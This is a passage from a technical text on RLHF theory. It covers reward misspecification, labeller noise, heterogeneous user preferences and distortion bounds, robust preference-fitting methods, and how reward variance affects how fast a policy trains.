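The extra term rises towards 2/3, which is the reward that the uniform policy loses compared with always giving the middle response. Lowering the temperature makes the bound worse here.

The extra term vanishes if π_β is log-linear, which Nika and colleagues assume at the start of their analysis. They also assume a log-linear reference, so log(π_β/π_ref) is linear in ψ up to a constant, and so is the true reward. A separate reward model that used ψ instead of φ could then represent the true reward too. The result is therefore a better argument for using a richer reward model than for skipping the reward model.

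In the split, ε_app corresponds to the approximation part of the fitting error. Raising the temperature reduces its effect on the regularised gap. Errors of at most ε_app have a range of at most 2ε_app, so the earlier bound M²/(8β) becomes ε_app²/(2β). For ε_app = 0.1 and β = 1, the new bound is 0.005, compared with 0.2 for the constant term in the reward-model bound.

This calculation assumes that the fitted reward is within ε_app of the true reward everywhere. A misspecified fit can have a much larger error where the policy samples than on the data used to fit it, as the straight-line example in the section on weighted fitting showed.

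### When people do not follow the preference model

A model rich enough to represent r* can still learn the wrong reward if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. Suppose labellers record the wrong winner 10% of the time. A response that should win with probability p is then recorded as the winner with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. Even with unlimited data, the fit turns a true reward gap of 1 into 0.78 and a true gap of 5 into 2.14. The smaller gap shrinks by 22% and the larger by 57%, so no single change of temperature corrects both. A developer who knows the error rate can correct the fit by using 0.1 + 0.8p in the likelihood.

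In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) present a method for when the developer does not know which labels are wrong. It treats wrong labels as rare outliers and estimates them along with the reward. They prove that the method recovers the true reward if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the number of comparisons, so the proof does not cover a constant error rate such as 10%.

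*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes theoretical work on inferring rewards from behaviour, in which the assumption that people always choose optimally was not robust to any misspecification. The Boltzmann model, however, which reduces to Bradley–Terry when there are two options, was robust to quite a range of misspecifications.

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, keep the simple reward model but reduce the noise in its fit. They first train a more flexible model of preferences. When fitting the simple model, they subtract the loss that the flexible model predicts on the labelled pairs, then add the average loss it predicts on fresh, unlabelled pairs from the reference policy. The two corrections cancel on average if the developer knows the reference policy.

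The corrections help because the best fit of a misspecified model depends on which pairs happen to be in the dataset, and the fresh pairs average out that chance variation. If the simple model is correct, the method has no advantage in large samples. Ye and colleagues write the expected loss of true reward as

R(θ̄) + (a term proportional to the estimator's variance) + (a smaller remainder),

where θ̄ is the parameter that ordinary fitting reaches with unlimited data and R(θ̄) is the loss at that parameter. Their method reduces the second term but leaves R(θ̄) unchanged. It therefore approaches the same wrong reward with fewer comparisons. In the split, both terms are part of the fitting error, and only a better preference model or reward model reduces the first.

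Lower variance still helped in the experiments. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, a GPT judge preferred the new method's responses to those of direct preference optimisation about 80% of the time. The gains were smaller on a summarisation task where the available reference policy differed from the one that produced the data.

When users disagree, a single reward function can also favour the response with lower average utility. Suppose a user prefers x to y with probability σ(k·(u(x) − u(y))), where u is that user's utility and k measures how consistently people choose. Let k = 10, and suppose 20% of users value response A at 1 and response B at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and B at 0.1. A has the higher average utility, 0.20 against 0.08, but it wins only 42% of comparisons. The learned reward therefore favours B however many comparisons the developer collects, because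 the logistic function flattens out and gives strong preferences too little extra weight.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a method achieves with unlimited data. They write β for the quantity called k here. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about k/2. With a KL constraint, the distortion of reinforcement learning from human feedback can grow exponentially in k. It can be unbounded if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. Nash learning, which looks for a policy that does well against every other policy the constraint allows, keeps the distortion near k/2.

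In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) trace the exponential growth to a mismatch between the reference policy and the distribution that produced the comparisons. They clip the learned reward and bound the logarithm of the density ratio between the two distributions by B. The distortion is then proportional to k·B, up to logarithmic factors, in a representative range of penalty strengths. For example, a density ratio of up to 1,000 gives B = 6.9. When the two distributions match, the distortion is of order k, which is the best possible up to a constant.

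The resulting remedy is to clip the reward and collect comparisons from the reference policy. Fresh comparisons from the current policy improve coverage but create a mismatch with the old reference. A developer could avoid this mismatch by also making the current policy the new reference. The remaining loss is part of the fitting error if r* means average utility, but the split has no term for it if r* means the reward that best explains the labels.

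### Accurate rewards that train slowly

A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still be a poor choice for training. Razin and colleagues show that training speed depends on the reward variance, which measures how much the learned reward varies across the current policy's responses. If all the likely responses have almost the same reward, the policy gradient is close to zero. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the initial reward variance to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this lower bound tenfold.

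One experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model against several rewards normalised to the same scale, and used a separate reward model in place of the true reward. The table shows four of these rewards.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Fitted to UltraFeedback pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
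| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True ranking with less separation | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the reward in the last row raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes over the data, training on a learned reward worked better than training on the true one. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and sometimes fell.

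After one pass, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.40 for accuracy and 0.94 for the average of the two. The formula for a tilted policy suggests why the combination predicts best. When the inverse temperature 1/β rises, the expected true reward under the learned reward's tilt changes at the rate

Cov(r*, r̂),

which is the product of the two standard deviations and the correlation between the rewards. A learned reward therefore needs both enough spread and enough agreement with the truth.

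Slow training is an optimisation error, which the three-way split leaves out. If the rewards are only too small by a constant factor, the developer can rescale them or lower β. Raising β would make training slower because it strengthens the pull towards the reference. Otherwise, the reward model has to separate the responses the policy currently gives. Fresh comparisons helped in the experiment, where the model fitted to the policy's own pairs had twice the reward variance of the one fitted to UltraFeedback.

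Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with four public reward models. One had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for that increase to carry over to the true reward.
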